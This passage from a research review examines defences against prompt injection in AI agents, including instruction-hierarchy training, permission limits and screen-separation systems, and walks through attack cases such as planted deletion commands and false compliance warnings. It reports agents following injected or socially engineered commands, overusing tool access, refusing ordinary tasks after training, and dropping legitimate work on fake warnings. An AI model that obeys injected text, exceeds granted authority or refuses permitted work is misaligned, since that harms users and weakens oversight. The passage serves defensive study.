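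The distinction was somewhat related to behaviour. In a separate set of 192 AgentDojo runs, the instruction direction separated successful attacks from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.835 at one late layer. On this measure, runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker looked more like runs with a genuine instruction. But changing the reading had little effect on the outcome, though a model might use the information in a form that one direction can't capture.

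In simpler tests, swapping only the part of the state along the instruction direction between a request for the weather and a request for a sum had a large effect. Swaps at layers 18 to 22 made Qwen2.5-7B switch tools in 82% to 98% of cases, while swaps at layers up to 16 never did. But both requests were genuine user instructions, so the direction must carry more than the difference between instructions and data. The experiment therefore shows that the model's choice of tool becomes sensitive to this direction late in the network, but not that the model uses the source of a command to decide whether to obey it.

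### Where the failure seems to lie

When an agent carries out an openly harmful request, failure to recognise the harm looks like the least likely cause. Rodríguez and colleagues could still read the harm from the internal representations of all eight models they tested, including those that then did what the user asked. This agrees with the logs in which agents named a danger and carried on. The finding is weak evidence about requests that hide their purpose, because a model can't represent harm that isn't visible in the text. None of these experiments measured how harmful an injected request looked to the model.

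For direct requests, the weak point is therefore the step from recognising harm to refusing. For injected requests, the evidence points more towards models misidentifying the source. They registered a stranger's text as the user's when it sounded like the user, and attacks worked best in those cases. Models may also fail to act on the source even when they identify it, since Yu and colleagues could read the difference between instructions and data inside the models but couldn't stop many attacks by changing it. An agent could both misidentify the source and fail to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, and strengthening its refusals would then leave the first fault in place.

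This ranking comes from open-weight models with up to about 120 billion parameters, most of which ran without extended reasoning. The agents called functions or used a shell, and none operated a desktop through screenshots. Using a desktop could change how a model tracks where text came from, because the attacker's words often arrive in a picture of the whole screen, where the same label covers the genuine page, the pop-up and the malicious email.

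## Refusing the operation or checking who authorised it

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that refusal is the wrong safeguard for most of what agents do. They want software outside the model to check each action against what the user has authorised.

### Harm in the text and harm in the action

Li and Zhao argue that disinformation is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise it and prevent the harm by not writing it. But a command to delete someone's account looks the same whether an administrator ordered it or a stranger planted it in a document. The command doesn't show what authority the user granted or where the instruction came from. Li and Zhao write auth(*a*) for the authority that an action *a* uses and *A* for the authority that the user granted. The action goes too far if auth(*a*) isn't contained in *A*, and it is also harmful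 if the instruction behind it came from an untrusted source.

Refusal also limits an agent to two choices, refusing or complying, whereas the safe response is often to do the task with less access. To archive one folder, an agent might use a tool that reaches only that folder or one that reaches the whole account. A score that counts refusals rates both the same, since the agent refused in neither case.

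Li and Zhao support this with *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with no attacker. Ten models read a document that set out the scope of the job, then chose tools for 1,543 requests involving email, shopping and files. They chose tools outside the smallest sufficient set in 44% to 61% of cases. That measure is strict, since an extra tool counts even if it has no more power than the others. The researchers also never told the models to use as little access as possible.

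Only six of the ten models abstain in under 1.5% of cases, though Li and Zhao say this of the models in general. GPT-5.4 gave an empty or unreadable answer to 22.8% of the requests. Still, models that overreach this often when nobody is attacking them are unlikely to stay within unenforced limits.

### Operations that are harmful whoever asks

The argument fits unauthorised operations better than overtly harmful ones. If a user asks an agent to install a backdoor on a computer it controls, the user has authorised the action and the instruction comes from the user's own prompt. A monitor that checks authorisation and the source of the instruction would let it through.

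Li and Zhao count obeying a malicious user as a failure, but a monitor could not detect from the grant or the source that the user is malicious. They leave open which harms the model itself should still prevent because the harm is in its output. Refusal is the obvious safeguard against those harms.

Refusal can also stop an injected request without the agent having to work out who wrote it, as when Claude stopped at the destructive command in Martin's PDF. But this works only while the harm is visible. Disguising the command, as Martin then did, wouldn't get it past a monitor that checks authority, because a user who wants a software environment set up hasn't authorised erasing the disk.

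### Training a model to rank its sources

Li and Zhao also claim that training can't make a model's actions safe, because the model's input doesn't show what the user has authorised or where a command came from. The command itself doesn't show this, but the input usually also contains the user's request, which roughly shows what the user has authorised, and software can label each text with its source. Instruction hierarchy training teaches models to use this information.

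Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the ranking that OpenAI uses: system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then text from tools. An ideal model starts with the set *B*<sub>0</sub> of all possible responses and works down the ranking. If *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of responses that satisfy source *i*, then

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if that set isn't empty, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise.

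So the model follows a source only where it can do so without breaking the instructions of a higher one.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests because of their content, while hierarchy training teaches it to follow the higher-ranked instruction regardless of what the lower-ranked one contains. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes two hierarchy-training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Each training example contains an instruction and a document with a second instruction injected into it. Both methods train the model to answer the original instruction rather than refuse, and SecAlign also trains it away from answering the injected one.

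Read literally, the ranking rule means the model should follow a lower source unless it conflicts with a higher one. An instruction on a page to delete a folder before writing a summary doesn't contradict the user's request for the summary. To refuse the extra step, the model has to infer that the user wouldn't want it, or have a standing instruction not to take orders from tools. This may help explain why injected steps have worked so well when they resembled part of the user's job.

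Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model wrote messages meant to make it break them. The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal injection test, compared with 44% before training. On a public test its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. People who could revise their attacks got the model to break the rules in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The human attacks targeted only the simple rules, so they don't show how the model would handle a planted request to delete files. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model became steadily more successful.

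The training can produce refusals too, because a safety policy in the system prompt outranks the user. With such a policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training data also included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, to keep the model from refusing too much. Without them, its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from training on much odder exercises. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The model has to tag the user's instruction instead of following it. The researchers divided performance when instructions conflict by performance when they don't. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 points for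 Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, and changed ordinary performance by less than two points on average.

In one of their cases, which resembles the coding attacks described earlier, a user wanted an analysis of a software project whose README included an instruction to run an installation command. Before training, Qwen tried to run the command. After training, it summarised the project and asked the user before running anything. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained model.

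Earlier models were poor at prioritising instructions by their source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open-weight models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted. It also cites a 2025 study in which claims of expertise overrode the priority order. But Meta SecAlign, also from 2025, cut attack success by more than half in *INFUSE*.

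Current agents still resist injections less well when the attacker is persistent. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, gave an automated attacker up to ten tries per case against computer-use agents. It succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 4% and 0% for a fixed, handwritten injection.

#### Did the training make agents worse?

Li and Zhao's evidence that training backfires comes mostly from their own earlier study, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026). In one example, models were told to delete a user's account as part of a supposed software test. An undefended Llama 3 model refused because it couldn't verify permission, but a version trained with StruQ deleted the account. The StruQ version complied with 78% of requests that used this kind of social engineering, compared with 22% for the undefended model.

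The example partly undermines Li and Zhao's argument. The undefended model identified the missing proof of authority from the text alone, which they believe a model can't learn to do reliably. The earlier study prints the attack as a plain request with no document around it, though the later paper places it in retrieved content. If the request was in the position reserved for instructions, StruQ had trained its model to follow it. The earlier study also measures security by how often a model refuses attacks, the kind of score Li and Zhao reject.

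The study also found that a SecAlign-trained Llama 3 completed 63.9% of ordinary agent tasks, down from 86.6%, and a SecAlign-trained Mistral completed 1.0%, down from 50.5%. Both refused nearly half of the tasks at the first step, before reading any outside text. The training data may explain these refusals. In the study's sample of it, the user asks for a list of a file's contents, the file contains an injected command, and the preferred answer declines the command and warns about it but doesn't give the list. Training on such answers rewards refusal, unlike training on the SecAlign data described above.

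Meta's own SecAlign model completed 85.6% of the tasks, so the damage isn't inevitable. When Li and Zhao labelled all tool results as untrusted, it completed 89.7% and never refused or warned of a threat. A model that has learned to disregard injected text should finish its task without comment, though Li and Zhao interpret this as a failure to defend itself. Developers need to know only which texts came from a tool, which their software already tracks, so Li and Zhao are wrong to object that developers would have to identify malicious texts before labelling them.

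### One deletion and three safeguards

A model that perfectly ranked its sources of instructions by authority would delete a folder for its user and ignore the same request on a web page. The main system-level options are meant to achieve this without relying on the model's judgment. Confirmation prompts make the agent ask the user before a risky action, permission limits restrict what the agent can do at all, and separation keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

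In an invented example, a user has a folder of old invoices. The user may ask the agent to delete it, or may want to keep it while a shared document that the agent reads contains an instruction to delete it. The table shows what each safeguard would do in each case.

| Safeguard | The user asks for the deletion | The document asks for it while the agent is writing a summary | The document asks for it while the agent is clearing out old folders |
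|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | The user approves | The question surprises the user, who probably says no | The question is one of many like it, and the user may approve |
| Permission limit | The deletion works if the user granted it | The deletion fails, because a summary needs no right to delete | The deletion fails only if the grant leaves this folder out |
| Separation | The agent deletes the folder | The planning model never sees the request and finishes the summary | The planning model can't use the folder's name until a trusted source confirms it |

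None of the three requires the agent to judge whether the deletion is harmful, so they work even if the request sounds ordinary. For the same reason, all three would let a user install a backdoor, unless someone other than the user had set the limits.

Confirmation prompts depend on the person who answers them. Operator's pauses, for example, gave no protection when the simulated user approved everything. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many security prompts start approving them without checking. Prompts also depend on what triggers them. If the model triggers them, injected text may stop it from doing so. If separate software triggers them, it has to recognise an action such as a deletion, which is difficult on a desktop because a click has the same form whatever button is under it.

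Permission limits come closest to what Li and Zhao propose. Their monitor would allow an action, narrow it or pass it to a person. Someone must first specify what the agent is permitted to do, which Li and Zhao list as an unsolved problem for open-ended tasks. An agent that works in the user's own account normally starts with all of the user's rights, including the right to delete every file. A permission limit alone also doesn't depend on who gave the instruction, so it can fail during the clear-out. Li and Zhao would check the source of the instruction as well, but they list tracking it through several tools as another unsolved problem.

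### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

A screenshot mixes trusted buttons with strangers' messages, so Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, starts by hiding the whole screen. It then uncovers the parts that only the program or the site's operator can change, using the accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen that screen readers use. One model plans and acts but receives only the uncovered parts. A second model receives the whole screen but can't act, and it can return only values of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address.

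The system must check such a value against an independent source, like the user's contact list, before the planning model can read it or use it in a consequential action. The system also splits any command found on a page into its program, options and targets, and checks each part against the task. If the user asked for a program, the system can allow an installation command but not a command that deletes a bank statement.

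Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an ordinary agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system that plans the whole task before it looks at the screen. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planning model. In the set-up tasks, the attacker injects a step and presents it as necessary for the user's job. In the swapped-value tasks, the attacker replaces a detail the agent needs, such as a colleague's address.

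| Test | Ordinary agent (%) | CaMeL-CUA (%) | SA-CUA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up tasks (65): attack succeeded | 38.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Set-up tasks: user's task completed | 98.5 | 27.7 | 81.5 |
| Swapped-value tasks (78): attack succeeded | 38.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped-value tasks: user's task completed | 60.3 | 29.5 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary desktop tasks (36), no attack: completed | 58.3 | 8.3 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary web tasks (99), no attack: completed | 91.9 | 19.2 | 49.5 |

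SA-CUA stopped every attack, and did so again with Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model. Under attack, it completed most of the set-up tasks and more of the swapped-value tasks than the ordinary agent. Without an attack, it completed 14 of the 36 desktop tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 21. It also completed about half as many web tasks as the ordinary agent. Some of these tasks require the agent to act on information from strangers that it can't check anywhere else, such as a seller's description of a used laptop. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching (reusing input that the model has already processed).

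SA-CUA also makes more work for users who give vague instructions. If a user says only to follow the instructions on the screen, it sends the task back and asks for more detail, because strangers would otherwise decide everything the agent does. Ordinary agents were most vulnerable to injection when users gave instructions like these.

The protection depends on the user's list of trusted sites and contacts, and on attackers not taking over any of them. Seip and colleagues also treat GitHub as a reference, although anyone can post there. In 160 screens they labelled by hand, the system left no free text from strangers visible, but it hid more than half of the trusted elements. It doesn't protect secrets, so an agent could still put private information in a public post.

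Seip and colleagues also ran ten of their harder attacks on Claude through Anthropic's standard computer-use service. Claude Opus 5 completed all ten tasks, and its training and the classifiers around it prevented the harm in every one. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor in two of the ten. Ten attacks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and the attacker didn't adapt.

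### Attacks that exploit caution

A simpler option is to tell the agent to be more careful. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that a safety instruction in the prompt made attacks using forged screen content succeed less often, but enough still succeeded that it also recommends enforcement outside the model. Fu and colleagues found that explicit policies in the prompt reduced successful attacks on coding agents but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

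An attacker may want the agent to refuse a legitimate task. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings in material that agents read while doing legitimate tasks, such as publishing a document. The warnings said that the item was under a compliance hold and prohibited any action on it. They were marked as unverified, and the official records showed no hold. The agents called functions instead of operating a screen. The table shows how often, over 51 pairs of tasks, an agent completed a task without the warning but failed it with the warning.

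| Model | Normal prompt (%) | Prompt that stresses caution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 41.2 |

Gemini was the hardest to fool with the normal prompt and the easiest with the cautious one. It completed 96% of the tasks without a warning under both prompts, so a test without warnings would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks under the cautious prompt even without a warning (71%, down from 88%), so the false warnings don't account for all of its failures.

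The cautious prompt was extreme. It told agents to stop and report to the user at any sign of a warning or restriction, so an agent that stopped was following its developer's instructions. Milder wording might have done less damage. Stopping to ask is also less disruptive than abandoning the task for good, but it leaves the checking to the user, which is how confirmation fatigue begins.

To fix this, Xiao told agents to check a warning against official records, or against the material itself, before giving up. On a subset of 15 tasks, the share completed despite the false warning rose from 13% with the cautious prompt to 100% with this instruction for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Xiao supplied labels showing which sources were official, but a real system would have to work that out itself.

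The gains were less consistent in 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 rose only from 31% to 38%. In a test with material that really was confidential, GPT-5.4 disclosed it in 3 of 7 cases with the remedy and 2 of 7 with the normal prompt, while the other two models disclosed less. Seven cases are too few to show whether the remedy makes agents more careless with real secrets.
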